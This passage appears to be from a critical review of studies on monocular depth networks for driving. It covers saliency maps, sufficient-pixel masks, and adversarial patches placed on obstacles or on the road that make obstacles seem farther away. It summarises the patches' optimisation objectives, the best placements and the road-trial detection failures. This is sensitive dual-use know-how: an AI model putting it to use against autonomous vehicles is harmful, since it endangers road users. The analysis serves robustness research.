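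This account combines several cues. Converging road edges are an example of linear perspective, but the faintness of distant trees is closer to haze, which is a separate cue. Zheng and colleagues define perspective broadly enough to include texture as well as geometry, so almost any salient part of a street could fit the definition. The maps would support the claim better if the definition had ruled out some parts of the image beforehand.

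The two examples also qualify the claim that depth predictions depend on the road. Liu and colleagues published maps for three networks, including Monodepth2, but the description of Monodepth2's map for the road sign mentions the pavement and trees rather than the carriageway. Two scenes are too few to show how common this is.

The three calculations differ in ways that affect what each map can show:

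| Study | Fixed region | What the map shows | Treatment of opposite signs | Networks with published maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Output | Influential input pixels | Absolute value for each colour | Monodepth2, GLPN, DPT |
| Yamanaka and colleagues | Input | Affected output pixels | Absolute value after summing | One convolutional network from 2018 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Output | Influential input pixels | Signs kept | Monodepth2 |

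For the attack itself, Zheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see only the network's output and so had no access to gradients. They instead deleted one part of the image at a time, filled the gap with plausible content and measured how much the target's predicted depth changed. In their example, where the target is again a road sign, the salient area included parts of the pavement and lawn.

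Deleting part of an image is closer to the edited-image experiments than to a gradient, because it measures the effect of a substantial change. But the result depends on what fills the gap. If new asphalt fills a gap in the road, the prediction may hardly change even in a network that relies on the road.

### Pixels that are enough for a depth map

The 2019 study by Hu, Zhang and Okatani measures something different from sensitivity. They looked for a small set of pixels from which a network could reproduce its usual depth map. If N is the depth network, I the image and M a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each of the n pixels, they minimise

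difference between N(I) and N(I × M) + λ × (sum of M)/n

The first term penalises changes in the depth map, the second penalises keeping pixels, and λ sets the balance between them. Optimising the mask directly gave noisy results, so a second network predicts the mask instead.

On indoor images, they conclude that a sparse set of pixels gives similar accuracy to the whole image. But for one network, keeping 59% of the pixels raised the error by 20%, and keeping 36% raised it by 37%. The masks still outperformed selecting pixels by edge strength alone, so the masks captured more than contrast.

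On KITTI, the masks always highlighted the area around the vanishing point. Hu, Zhang and Okatani suggest that the vanishing point may reveal the geometry of the scene, or that training may have emphasised distant areas because errors in metres tend to be largest there. They could not distinguish between these explanations. In one image, the mask included a guard rail but not a white line on the road, even though the line had strong edges.

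The missing line is weak evidence against the idea that networks need road markings. The masks apply to the whole depth map rather than to one obstacle, and the method can drop a useful pixel if other pixels carry the same information. The network may have been able to recover the direction of the road from the guard rail without the line.

Two of the same researchers, Hu and Okatani (2019), compared these masks with an attack in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*. The attack added faint noise to whole indoor images, changing every pixel by the same small amount and using the gradient only to set the direction of the change. Hu and Okatani then removed the pixels that the mask marked as unnecessary. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the depth map.

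| Input to the depth network | No attack | Weaker noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.555 | 1.055 | 1.139 |
| Mask computed from the clean image | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| Mask computed from the attacked image | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.943 |
| As above, with noise designed for the masked system | 0.683 | 1.052 | 1.108 |

With the clean mask, the noise had very little effect. Hu and Okatani conclude that the attack worked mainly through pixels the network did not need for a reasonable depth estimate. If the same is true of driving networks, their predictions could be highly sensitive to the road even if the networks get little useful information from it.

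Another possible explanation is that removing pixels disrupted noise designed for the whole image. The last row gives this some support, because noise designed for the masked system was almost as harmful as the original attack. However, that noise could also alter the mask, so the result does not show that the remaining pixels were vulnerable by themselves. Hu and Okatani tested only one convolutional network, now outdated, and only on indoor scenes.

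### From sensitivity to reliance

A gradient describes how a prediction responds to a very small change in the image, whereas reliance concerns what would happen if the information were missing or misleading. A network can therefore rely on pixels where the gradient is small. For instance, once the shadow under a car is dark enough, making it slightly lighter or darker might not change MonoDepth's prediction, so the saliency there would be low. Removing the shadow could still make the car disappear from the depth map.

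A saliency map cannot identify which cue a depth network uses. The strip of road below a car contains the car's shadow, its contact point with the ground, bare asphalt and often a lane marking, and a network that used any one of these could produce high saliency there. A map may also just reflect contrast, because changing a pixel on an edge alters the edge's strength or apparent position.

When a model predicts relative depth, changing a road pixel might alter the scale or offset of the entire depth map. This would change the value predicted for the car without moving the car relative to anything else in the scene. Liu and colleagues' formula would still count the change as sensitivity of the car's depth. Comparing the change at the car with the change elsewhere in the depth map would reveal whether the whole map had changed.

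Studies of image classifiers also give reasons for caution about gradient maps. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) calls gradient saliency and similar methods heuristic because they do not optimise a well-defined notion of relevance, and recommends checking their results afterwards. *F-Fidelity* (2024) scored how faithfully maps reflect a classifier's behaviour. In its examples, plain gradient maps scored worse than Grad-CAM, and the paper describes them as noisier. These findings may not carry over to depth networks.

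More basically, a gradient map might reveal little about the trained network. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for the finding that saliency maps can look plausible even when they do not depend on the model. This finding is about saliency methods in general and does not prove that gradient maps of depth are wrong. One way to check them is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the maps again. If the road near the obstacle still stood out, the cause would be the network's architecture or the image rather than anything learned from driving scenes. Liu and colleagues cite the 2018 paper but report no check of this kind.

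Ali and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation on eight depth models, including Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro. Their system assigned a likely cause, such as a reflective surface or a lack of texture, to regions where a model's depth was wrong. Five people judged 300 of these regions without seeing the system's labels, and the labels matched their consensus no better than chance. The researchers also edited images to see whether the errors changed as they should if the labels were right. Only one of the four tests supported its label, and the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

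The label for reflections matched the annotations well on two sets of real indoor images, scoring 0.83 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.39 on computer-generated images. Real depth sensors often return no reading from mirrors and windows, and the label seems to have detected these missing readings rather than the reflective surfaces. The generated images had no missing readings. In driving images, "road" may similarly stand in for "close to the obstacle" or "low in the picture", and the published saliency maps do not separate these possibilities.

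## Adversarial patches attached to obstacles

A patch attached to an obstacle replaces some of the obstacle's pixels, so it can change the predicted distance even if the network does not depend on the road. This makes it a useful baseline for patches laid on the road. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2020 and 2024 on convolutional networks that are now outdated.

### A patch made to look far away

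Yamanaka and colleagues made patches with target depths of 3 m and 150 m for two convolutional networks trained on KITTI. Guo's 2018 network learned to reproduce the output of a stereo network, while Lee's 2019 network learned from measured distances and had a more complex structure. Some patches targeted one network and others targeted both.

With the patches pasted into KITTI images, Guo's network predicted roughly the intended depth in the patch area. Lee's network was harder to mislead, especially with the patches made for both networks. Results were similar for printed patches photographed in real scenes. The results appear as depth maps without average errors, so the size of the difference between the networks is unknown.

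The 150 m patch made for Lee's network had almost no effect on that network's prediction near the bottom of the image, but brought it closer to the intended depth near the top. Yamanaka and colleagues attribute this to a close link between the network's depth estimates and vertical position in the image.

The ground contact relation explains how such a link could form. A full-size KITTI image is 375 pixels high, and its bottom row is roughly 200 pixels below the horizon row. A line of sight through the bottom row meets a flat road about 6 m from the camera (1,190/200), so nothing visible there can be much farther away. A network trained on such images can learn a strong default prediction that low pixels are near, which the image content has to override. Above the horizon row, a pixel may show a nearby tree or a distant hill, so a patch that looks far away conflicts less with the training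 images.

However, the comparison involves only a few photographs. A network with this prior might also predict a large depth for an ordinary poster near the top of the image. Photographing an unoptimised pattern in both places would have shown how much the patch itself contributed. The prior also implies that the 3 m patch should work better near the bottom than near the top, but Yamanaka and colleagues do not report that comparison.

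They also found that a printed patch made for Lee's network had little effect on Guo's, even though it looked much like a patch that worked on Guo's network.

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, tested smaller patches on six self-supervised networks. The patches covered about 0.5% to 2% of the image and appeared at random positions rather than on obstacles. The researchers optimised them to disrupt the networks' internal features rather than to produce a particular depth. The smallest patches raised the root-mean-square error of the depth map by 8% to 23%, and the largest by 26% to 54%.

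Patches transferred unevenly between these networks. Patches covering 1% of the image and made for four other networks raised Monodepth2's error by 11% to 13%, about as much as its own patch did (13%). Monodepth2's patch raised the error of the other networks by at most 5%. Error was measured against laser measurements of the scene behind the patch, so any opaque square would add some. Mathew and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary square of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the optimised pattern.

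### Optimising for the whole obstacle

Yamanaka's patches change the predicted depth of the surface they cover, so most of a car may still appear at its correct distance. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), Cheng, Liang and colleagues optimised patches to make the entire obstacle seem farther away. They pasted a photograph of the obstacle, with the patch on it, into random driving scenes and minimised the squared reciprocal of the predicted depth at every pixel of the obstacle. A reciprocal of zero corresponds to infinite distance. Another term in the objective made the patch look natural, for example like dirt or rust.

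The obstacle's size in each scene determined how high in the image it was pasted. Combining the size and ground contact relations gives y/h = Y/H, so with a camera 1.65 m above the road, the ground contact point of a 1.5 m tall car is always 1.1 times the car's apparent height below the horizon row. Apparent size and ground contact therefore both indicated the correct distance, and a patch could succeed only by overriding whichever cue the network used.

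Cheng and colleagues also optimised the patch's location. The patch started as a rectangle covering the whole obstacle and shrank to a set share of the obstacle's area, which was one ninth of the rear in the main vehicle tests. Gradient-based optimisation cannot move a hard edge, because a very small shift leaves every pixel unchanged. The researchers therefore gave the rectangle soft edges, so that moving a border even slightly changed the image and the predicted depth.

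They measured the effect in two ways:

- **Mean depth error:** the absolute change in predicted depth caused by the patch, averaged over all the obstacle's pixels.
- **Affected-region ratio:** the share of the obstacle's pixels whose predicted depth changes by at least 10 m.

In the simulated tests, both measures compare the network's predictions for the same scene with and without the patch, so they exclude the network's ordinary error. Neither records whether the predicted depth became nearer or farther. The second measure is useful because a mean depth error of 10 m could mean that the predicted depth changed by 10 m across the whole car or by 20 m across only half of it.

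### Where on the vehicle the patch works best

Cheng and colleagues tested Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth on 100 KITTI scenes with the vehicle 7 m from the camera. They divided the vehicle's rear into nine equal regions and optimised a separate patch for each. They compared these patches with their learned region and with an older search method that moves a fixed-size patch step by step. The table gives the mean depth error in metres.

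| Patch location | Monodepth2 | Depth Hints | ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned region | 16.84 | 15.23 | 6.31 |
| Step-by-step search | 13.90 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| Region 1 | 3.70 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Region 2 | 7.41 | 4.66 | 4.23 |
| Region 3 | 5.20 | 3.92 | 1.33 |
| Region 4 | 7.31 | 5.58 | 4.89 |
| Region 5 | 14.95 | 7.70 | 5.66 |
| Region 6 | 9.69 | 2.37 | 1.36 |
| Region 7 | 3.23 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
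| Region 8 | 7.74 | 4.44 | 4.91 |
| Region 9 | 5.36 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

On Monodepth2, a patch in the best fixed region caused more than four times as much error as a patch of the same size in the worst. Region 5 was the best fixed region for all three networks. Patches in the learned region always caused more error than those in region 5, but the margin was large only on Depth Hints. Since the learned rectangle could change its proportions as well as its position, some of its advantage may have come from its shape.

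The results do not suggest that patches work best near the ground. If the regions are numbered row by row in a three-by-three grid, region 5 is the centre of the car's rear and regions 7 to 9 are the bottom row. The errors on Monodepth2 fit this layout, because each of the four regions that would border the centre gave a larger error than any of the corners. The top and bottom rows would both average 5.4 m on Monodepth2, compared with 10.7 m for the middle row. Patches in the bottom row would be weaker than those in the top row on Depth Hints and slightly stronger on ManyDepth.

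The results for pedestrians were similar. Cheng and colleagues divided the pedestrian into three regions, and a patch on the third caused the smallest depth error on every network, between 4.08 m and 5.06 m. Patches on the other two caused errors between 8.66 m and 11.78 m. If the regions are numbered from head to foot, the patch was least effective nearest the ground.

Proximity is a simpler explanation for the car results than any depth cue. The depth error is averaged over the whole car, and a patch in the centre is closer on average to the rest of the car than one in a corner. In a convolutional network, nearby pixels influence each depth prediction more than distant ones, so a central patch should do well even if the network treats every part of the car alike. A road patch just below a car could benefit in the same way.

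A patch on the lower bodywork leaves the shadow on the road in place, so this experiment did not test the dark edge beneath an obstacle, the cue that van Dijk and de Croon found MonoDepth relied on. The results therefore do not contradict their finding.

The results do show that the point where the car meets the ground did not determine Monodepth2's depth estimate. With KITTI's camera, a car at 7 m has this contact point 170 pixels below the horizon row. If most of the 16.84 m error was overestimation, the patch raised the car's average predicted distance to about 24 m. A car at that distance would normally have its contact point only 50 pixels below the horizon row, but the patch had not moved the contact point. Monodepth2 may rely on ground contact in ordinary images, but a pattern on the car can outweigh that cue.

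### Separating location from objective

Cheng and colleagues combined two improvements, so they also tested each separately on Monodepth2. The table gives the mean depth error, with the affected-region ratio in brackets. Tests without region learning used region 5.

| Depth that the optimisation tries to change | Region 5 | Learned region |
|---|---|---|
| Patch area only | 8.47 m (23%) | 6.38 m (16%) |
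| Whole vehicle | 14.95 m (52%) | 16.84 m (65%) |

In region 5, switching to the whole-vehicle objective added 6.48 m to the depth error. Learning the region added another 1.89 m, but when the objective covered only the patch area, learning the region reduced the error by 2.09 m. Cheng and colleagues explain that the patch-only objective contains no information about the rest of the vehicle, so it cannot guide the search to a location that affects the whole vehicle.

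Location matters more than the gain of 1.89 m suggests, because that gain is measured against region 5, the best of the nine fixed regions. With the whole-vehicle objective, the nine regions averaged an error of 7.18 m, less than half the error at the learned location. The study gives only one value for each combination, so the small difference between region 5 and the learned region is less certain than the large difference between objectives.

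The affected-region ratios show that the patch changed predicted depth beyond its own area in every case. The patch covered about 11% of the vehicle's rear, but predicted depth changed by at least 10 m over 16% to 23% of the vehicle even when the objective targeted only the patch. When the objective targeted the whole vehicle, this share rose to between 52% and 65%.

In further tests on Monodepth2, with the vehicle between 7 m and 35 m away, the mean depth error decreased with distance but stayed above 3 m. An error of 3 m is serious for a vehicle 7 m away, but at 35 m it is less than a tenth of the true distance.

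### The road trial

Cheng and colleagues filmed a real vehicle on three routes, with and without a printed patch. They converted the depth maps into three-dimensional points, which they passed to PointPillars, a network that detects objects in such points.

| Route | Error without patch | Error with patch | Detected without patch | Detected with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 98.32% | 9.62% |
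| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 85.92% | 2.70% |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 86.57% | 2.49% |
| All | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 90.70% | 5.16% |

The totals cover 1,291 frames without the patch and 1,278 with it. The effect was large on every route, despite turns and changes in light and background. These results are much stronger evidence for a physical effect than a few photographs would be.

But the frames are not independent, because each condition has only about four minutes of video, sampled five times a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The trial also compared the patched car only with a bare one, not with one carrying an ordinary sticker of the same size. The same frame cannot show the car both with and without the patch, so the road errors must use a different reference from the simulated ones. This means the 7.77 m is not directly comparable with the 16.84 m in simulation.

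When detection failed, PointPillars usually missed the car entirely rather than placing it too far away, because the patch distorted the shape formed by the three-dimensional points. A patch that moved every point back by the same amount might leave a recognisable car at the wrong distance. An uneven depth error could be more dangerous than a uniform one for a vehicle that relies on such a detector.

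### Extending the effect across the obstacle

*APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) aimed for a patch that would change the predicted depth of an entire obstacle and work on many obstacles of the same class. During optimisation, an object detector found the cars or people in KITTI images, and the method placed the patch at the centre of each. The objective has one term that uses the squared difference between predicted and target depth for pixels under the patch, and another that uses the unsquared difference for the rest of the box around the obstacle.

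*APARATE* squares the loss term for the area under the patch, which is meant to slow progress there so that the optimisation concentrates on the rest of the obstacle. But if x is the gap between the predicted and target disparity, the slope of x² is 2x, which is smaller than the slope of x only when x is below 0.5. The paper scales disparity from 0 at the farthest point in the image to 1 at the nearest, and defines close obstacles as those above 0.5. If the target is 0, x starts above 0.5 for every close obstacle, and the squared term is initially steeper. The patches did affect whole obstacles, but the stated reason does not fully explain why.

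Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, kept the squared term for the patch area and replaced the term for the rest of the car with an exponential, which has a steeper slope at every x (eˣ > 2x). On Monodepth2, the patch term alone gave a mean depth error of 7.34 m, the term for the rest of the car alone gave 17.72 m, and the two together gave 19.18 m. In Cheng's ablation, the choice of pixels in the objective also had a large effect.

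The patch's shape made almost no difference when the aim was to make the car look farther away. The error was 19.18 m for both rectangles and free-form quadrilaterals and 19.27 m for circles. A rectangle left at its starting position and shape gave 16.53 m. When Zhao and colleagues tried to blend the car into the background, rectangles did somewhat worse (9.54 m) than the other two shapes (about 11.7 m).

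*SAAM* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) tested four networks on indoor scenes, using patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a painting on a wall. One of the networks, GLPN, has a transformer encoder. A patch covering 5% of the image gave an error of 0.59 on Monodepth2 and 0.49 on GLPN, measured on the networks' output scale rather than in metres. GLPN was somewhat more resistant, but the transformer may not be the reason, because the networks also differ in their training.

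*SAAM* also tests a random pattern as a control, which the road trial did not. The random pattern gave an error of 0.01 and changed no pixel by more than the threshold of 0.1, while the optimised patch gave an error of 0.58. In these indoor tests, the error came almost entirely from the optimised pattern rather than from the presence of a patch.

### Why the affected-region ratios disagree

*APARATE*, *SAAM* and Zhao's study all report ratios close to 100%, but each defines the ratio differently. Yamanaka's method is a useful check because all the later studies tested a version of it.

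| Test | Pixels counted | Smallest change counted | New method | Yamanaka's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whole vehicle | 10 m | 65% | 23% |
| *APARATE*, close obstacles | Box around obstacle | 0.1 in scaled disparity | 99% | 26% |
| *APARATE*, far obstacles | Box around obstacle | 0.01 in scaled disparity | 87% | 14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whole car | 0.01 in disparity | 98% | 44% |
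| *SAAM* | Patch only | 0.1 on the output scale | 99% | 98% |

The ratio for Yamanaka's method ranges from 14% to 98%. The highest value comes from *SAAM*, which counts only pixels inside the patch. Its 99% for the new method therefore shows that the patch changed the depth predicted for its own pixels, but it doesn't show whether the effect spread across an obstacle.

A low threshold can also hide large differences in depth error. In Zhao's tests, using only the term for the patch area still affected 95% of the car, three percentage points less than the full method, but the mean depth error was less than half as large. Many of the affected pixels must have changed only slightly.

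*APARATE*'s headline error of more than 14 m is hard to interpret. The paper reports a change of 0.55 in scaled disparity for close obstacles and treats it as a 55% increase in distance, so that a car at 20 m would appear to be at 31 m. But distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so if the scaled value fell from 0.8 to 0.25, the car would appear roughly three times as far away. Zhao and colleagues did, however, obtain a similar error of 16.68 m when they recreated the attack.

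They also re-ran Cheng's published code on Monodepth2 and obtained a mean depth error of 7.19 m, less than half the 16.84 m that Cheng and colleagues reported for the same network and a similar patch size. Different car images or scenes could explain the gap. *APARATE* also found that Cheng's patch had a weak effect, but describes the patch as trained at one fixed distance. Cheng varied the vehicle's size and position during optimisation, so *APARATE* may have compared its own patch with a weaker version of Cheng's. Without a shared benchmark, the ranking of these methods is uncertain. It is more certain that a patch can affect much more than the area it covers, because Cheng, *APARATE* and Zhao all report this.

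### Switchable patches and newer models

In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a fixed patch whose effect depends on its surroundings. A visible trigger, such as coloured light on the patch or another object nearby, switches it from harmless to harmful or from one harmful effect to another. In depth estimation, the two harmful effects are making an obstacle seem farther away or nearer. They tested the attack on four depth models, some convolutional and some transformer-based, on networks for other vision tasks, and on an unmanned ground vehicle.

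The study also offers a proof that, in any nonlinear network trained end to end, some pixels outside an object can change how the network responds to the object's own pixels. This explains why a separate object could act as a trigger. But the proof doesn't establish how strong this influence is or where in the image it comes from. It would apply equally to the road, the sky or a building, so it does not specifically support road dependence.

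Experiments on obstacle patches from 2020 to 2024 provide little evidence about today's foundation models. Cheng, *APARATE* and Zhao all used Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth, which share the same general design, so agreement among the three studies is weak evidence about other architectures. None of these studies tested Depth Anything, Depth Pro or UniDepth, and neither did Yamanaka, Mathew or *SAAM*.

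The results on patch location are especially uncertain for transformers, because a central patch might lose some of its advantage if proximity to the patch matters less in these models. A test on a model that predicts relative depth would have to fit the scale and offset to pixels outside the obstacle. Otherwise, the fit could hide part of the error that the patch caused.

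## Adversarial patches laid on the road

A patch on the road could affect more obstacles than a patch on a car, because it could affect every obstacle that appears beyond it. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested road patches on the eight networks from their saliency study, with an attack they call Adversarial Road Marking (AdvRM). They also compared the road with two other places for the patch.

### How AdvRM optimises a patch

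Liu and colleagues insert the patch into the lane ahead of the camera, in correct perspective. They then paste a photograph of a car, pedestrian or roadblock so that its lower edge touches the far edge of the patch. The obstacle stands about 12 m from the camera, and the patch fills the lane between roughly 7 m and the obstacle.

With KITTI's camera, this patch would cover about two and a half times as many pixels as the rear of a car 1.5 m tall and 1.8 m wide. In their main vehicle tests, Cheng and colleagues used patches that covered one ninth of the vehicle's rear, so a stronger effect from AdvRM would not by itself show that the road is a better location.

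The optimisation minimises

−(β × A + B) + λ × (appearance penalty + σ × C)

A and B are the average predicted depths of two groups of obstacle pixels. Group A contains the pixels whose predicted depth has risen by less than the obstacle's average, and group B contains the rest. Since β is greater than 1, group A counts for more, which helps the predicted depth rise by a similar amount across the whole obstacle. C is the average change in the predicted depth of the patch itself. The appearance penalty keeps the pattern close to an ordinary road marking.

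Liu and colleagues include C because a visible dent or bump in the road's depth map would reveal the patch. C also makes the results easier to interpret, because it penalises a patch that merely stretches the whole depth map and so changes its own predicted depth. But C is only a penalty, and Liu and colleagues give no figures for how far the patch's depth moved.

The white-box attack used 100 KITTI scenes and 150 photographs of obstacles, 90 for optimisation and 60 for testing. The objective averages over obstacles and their positions but keeps the background fixed, which suggests a separate patch for each scene. The patches were tested with new obstacles, but possibly in the same scenes used to optimise them.

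### Results on eight networks

Liu and colleagues measure the effect with the mean relative shift ratio. If D is the sum of the network's output over all the obstacle's pixels without the patch, and D′ is the same sum with the patch, the ratio is

r = (D′ − D)/D

A ratio of 0 means no overall change, 1 means the output doubled, and a negative value means the obstacle appeared nearer. They also report an affected-region ratio, which here is the share of the obstacle's pixels whose output rises by more than 14%. The table gives the shift ratio for each type of obstacle, followed by the averages of both measures.

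| Network | Pedestrians | Cars | Roadblocks | Average shift | Average affected region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Hints | 1.319 | 0.941 | 1.108 | 1.123 | 0.944 |
| Monodepth2 | 2.431 | 1.868 | 3.157 | 2.485 | 0.976 |
| ManyDepth | 0.977 | 0.583 | 1.211 | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| MiDaS | 0.329 | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.833 |
| AdaBins | 2.151 | 1.008 | 2.334 | 1.831 | 0.999 |
| GLPN | 0.649 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.398 | 0.839 |
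| Depth Anything | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.973 |
| DPT | 5.589 | 3.562 | 4.314 | 4.488 | 0.999 |

The patches made every type of obstacle look farther away on every network. The overall mean is 1.507, but DPT raises it considerably. The median is about 1.02, and the mean of the other seven networks is 1.08. Liu and colleagues cite the DINOv2 paper for the network they call DPT, so it may combine DINOv2's features with DPT's output stage.

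The patches changed the estimated depth of cars less than that of pedestrians and roadblocks on all eight networks. One possible reason is that KITTI contains many cars, so networks trained on it may have learned to estimate their depth more reliably.

The shift also covered most of each obstacle. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold from 14% to 50%, apparently on Monodepth2, the affected-region ratio fell only from 0.976 to 0.887. This could matter for a vehicle that detects objects from three-dimensional points, because in Cheng and colleagues' road trial, the detector missed the car when the errors were uneven. AdvRM's tests did not include such a detector.

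Liu and colleagues also compared AdvRM with the obstacle patch of Cheng and colleagues. With one car in the scene, the road patch had a shift ratio of 1.868 and the obstacle patch 1.019. With three pedestrians, the ratios were 2.417 and 0.136. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap with pedestrians to the obstacle patch working only on the obstacle it was made for. This is an advantage of the road patch, but it follows from the design of the two attacks and is little evidence of which cues the network uses. The comparison with one car is harder to interpret because the patches probably differed greatly in size.

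### Why the ratio cannot rank networks

According to Liu and colleagues, all eight networks output relative depth, and the shift ratio was meant to make the networks' results comparable. Dividing by D removes an unknown scale, since multiplying every output by the same number leaves r unchanged, but it does not remove an unknown offset.

Suppose the output is proportional to Z + c, where Z is the distance in metres and c is the offset expressed in metres. If the obstacle's apparent distance changes from Z to Z′, the ratio is

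r = (Z′ − Z)/(Z + c)

A change from 12 m to 30 m gives a ratio of 18/12, or 1.5, with no offset and 18/22, or 0.82, with an offset of 10 m. Two networks could therefore make the same error and receive very different ratios.

Liu and colleagues take the mean of 1.507 to imply that an obstacle at 12 m appears to be at 30 m, and they repeat this in their conference slides. This is correct only if there is no offset. An offset of 10 m would put the obstacle at about 45 m, and an offset of −5 m would put it at about 23 m. Averaging ratios from networks with different offsets makes the conversion even less certain.

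The 14% threshold has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues equate it with an error of at least 2.7 m at 12 m, but 14% of 12 m is 1.7 m. Adding an offset of about 7 m to the distance would reconcile the two figures, but they do not mention one.

Some models output relative inverse depth, in which larger values mean nearer. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, uses one such model, Depth Anything V2. To convert the output to metres, the benchmark projects laser measurements into the image and fits the unknown scale and offset to the inverse of the measured distances.

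Taking the reciprocal without such a fit can compress large errors. If the offset in inverse depth corresponds to 1/20 per metre, a change from 12 m to 30 m gives a ratio of only 0.6, and even an obstacle that appeared infinitely far away would give a ratio of only 1.67. This compression might explain some of the low ratios in the table, but Liu and colleagues do not say how they converted inverse outputs to depth. MiDaS's average of 0.313 is therefore not good evidence that it is more robust than DPT.

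Comparisons within one network are safer. If two patches act on the same network with the obstacle at the same distance, Z + c is the same for both, so it cancels when we divide one shift ratio by the other. This assumes that the output is linear in depth and that the offset is the same for every image. Under those assumptions, we can use the shift ratios to compare how much more effective one patch location is than another.

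### The comparison of locations

Liu and colleagues tested Monodepth2 with patches in three locations: above the obstacle, to its right, and on the road in front of it. The table gives the shift ratios.

| Obstacle | Above | To the right | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.272 | 0.214 | 2.431 |
| Cars | 0.411 | 0.292 | 1.868 |
| Roadblocks | 0.513 | 0.433 | 3.157 |

The road patch had 4.5 to 9 times the effect of the patch above the obstacle, and 6 to 11 times the effect of the patch to the right. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the depth estimates depend on the road, and it is more direct evidence than their saliency maps.

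However, the three patches differed in their position relative to the obstacle as well as in the surface they were on. The road patch touched the obstacle's lower edge. Liu and colleagues describe the patch on the right as standing beside the lane like a roadside billboard. If the obstacle stood in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, the gap between it and this patch in the resized images that the networks received would have been about 40 pixels for a car 1.8 m wide and about 75 pixels for a pedestrian 0.5 m wide.

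The results are consistent with an effect of that gap. The road patch shifted the estimated depth of pedestrians more than that of cars, while the patch on the right had a larger effect on cars, which would have been closer to it. But the patch above the obstacle also affected cars more, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether it touched the obstacle, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the gap matters.

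Closeness probably also matters more for Monodepth2 than for a transformer, and it could explain why central patches succeeded in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Repeating the location test on one of the five transformers would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

The road patch also replaced the strip of road right beneath the obstacle. An earlier network, MonoDepth, responded strongly to a dark edge in that strip, where a real car casts its shadow. A patch there may interfere with the obstacle's apparent lower boundary even if the rest of the road doesn't affect the network's depth estimate.

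The three patches covered roughly the same area, but the road patch narrowed with distance, as a flat marking does, while the other two were rectangles. Liu and colleagues kept the other settings the same. However, they had chosen some of those settings separately for different networks in the road tests, so the settings may have suited a road patch better than a patch elsewhere. They report no error bars, and they say in the checklist submitted with the paper that they do not consider statistical significance important in their experiments.

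Random variation and small differences in shape are unlikely to explain a factor of 4.5 or more, but closeness to the obstacle might. Researchers could help separate the effect of closeness from that of being on the road by testing a patch standing off the road but touching the obstacle's side, or a road patch as far from the obstacle as the billboard was. Without that comparison, the test shows only that the road just below an obstacle was the most effective of three locations on one network from 2019.

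### Patch size and distance from the obstacle

Liu and colleagues ran two further tests related to closeness, but they used MiDaS, GLPN and Depth Anything rather than Monodepth2, so the results cannot directly fill the gaps in the location test.

In one test, they reduced the patch's height in the image from 70 pixels to as few as 30. The effect decreased, but the shift ratio was still about 0.25 at 40 pixels, compared with averages of between 0.31 and 0.50 for the three networks with the full-size patch. The patch stayed against the obstacle, so this presumably removed the part nearest the camera. At 40 pixels, the patch would have kept only about half its original area, because the lane is widest in the image near the camera. If the figure of 0.25 applies to all three networks, the remaining half produced between 50% and 80% of the effect. The strip of road near the obstacle may matter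 more than the strip near the camera, but confirming this would require a test that removed the far half instead.

In the other test, Liu and colleagues moved the obstacle up the image by up to 20 pixels without moving the patch. As the gap widened, the shift ratio and the affected-region ratio both fell for MiDaS and Depth Anything. For GLPN, they remained at a level that Liu and colleagues call satisfactory.

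The difference between GLPN and the other two is hard to explain by architecture alone, since Liu and colleagues class all three as transformers. The result does show that a road patch can work without touching the obstacle. But 20 pixels is a small gap in the image, about half the estimated gap between the billboard and a car.

Moving the obstacle up in the image also places it farther from the camera. By the ground contact relation, an obstacle that starts at 12 m and rises by 20 pixels in these resized images stands at about 16 m. The test therefore introduced a gap of about 4 m on the road and increased the distance from the camera at the same time. Either change could reduce the shift ratio, and a fixed error in metres would also give a smaller ratio at 16 m than at 12 m.

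Jiang and colleagues studied a different task, object detection, using a patch on a stop sign that became harmful when a traffic cone stood beside it. Against the YOLOv5 detector, the attack's success rate fell from 95.5% when the cone was within 5 cm of the sign to 51.5% when it was 15 to 20 cm away. They suggest that the likely causes are the limited range of cone positions used in the optimisation and the limited area from which a convolutional network draws information. Either could also affect a road patch, although a detector's response to a stop sign may not be a good guide to predicted depth.

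### Transfer to other obstacles

A road patch is useful to an attacker only if it works on obstacles that were not used to optimise it. Liu and colleagues tested this by making patches with one type of obstacle and applying them to the other two. The table shows their average results for each network. The last column is the second average divided by the first, so a constant offset should largely cancel.

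| Network | Shift, same type of obstacle | Shift, other types | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Hints | 0.96 | 0.58 | 61% |
| Monodepth2 | 3.39 | 2.34 | 69% |
| ManyDepth | 1.23 | 0.76 | 62% |
| MiDaS | 0.30 | 0.27 | 89% |
| AdaBins | 2.40 | 1.57 | 65% |
| GLPN | 0.67 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Depth Anything | 0.46 | 0.37 | 81% |
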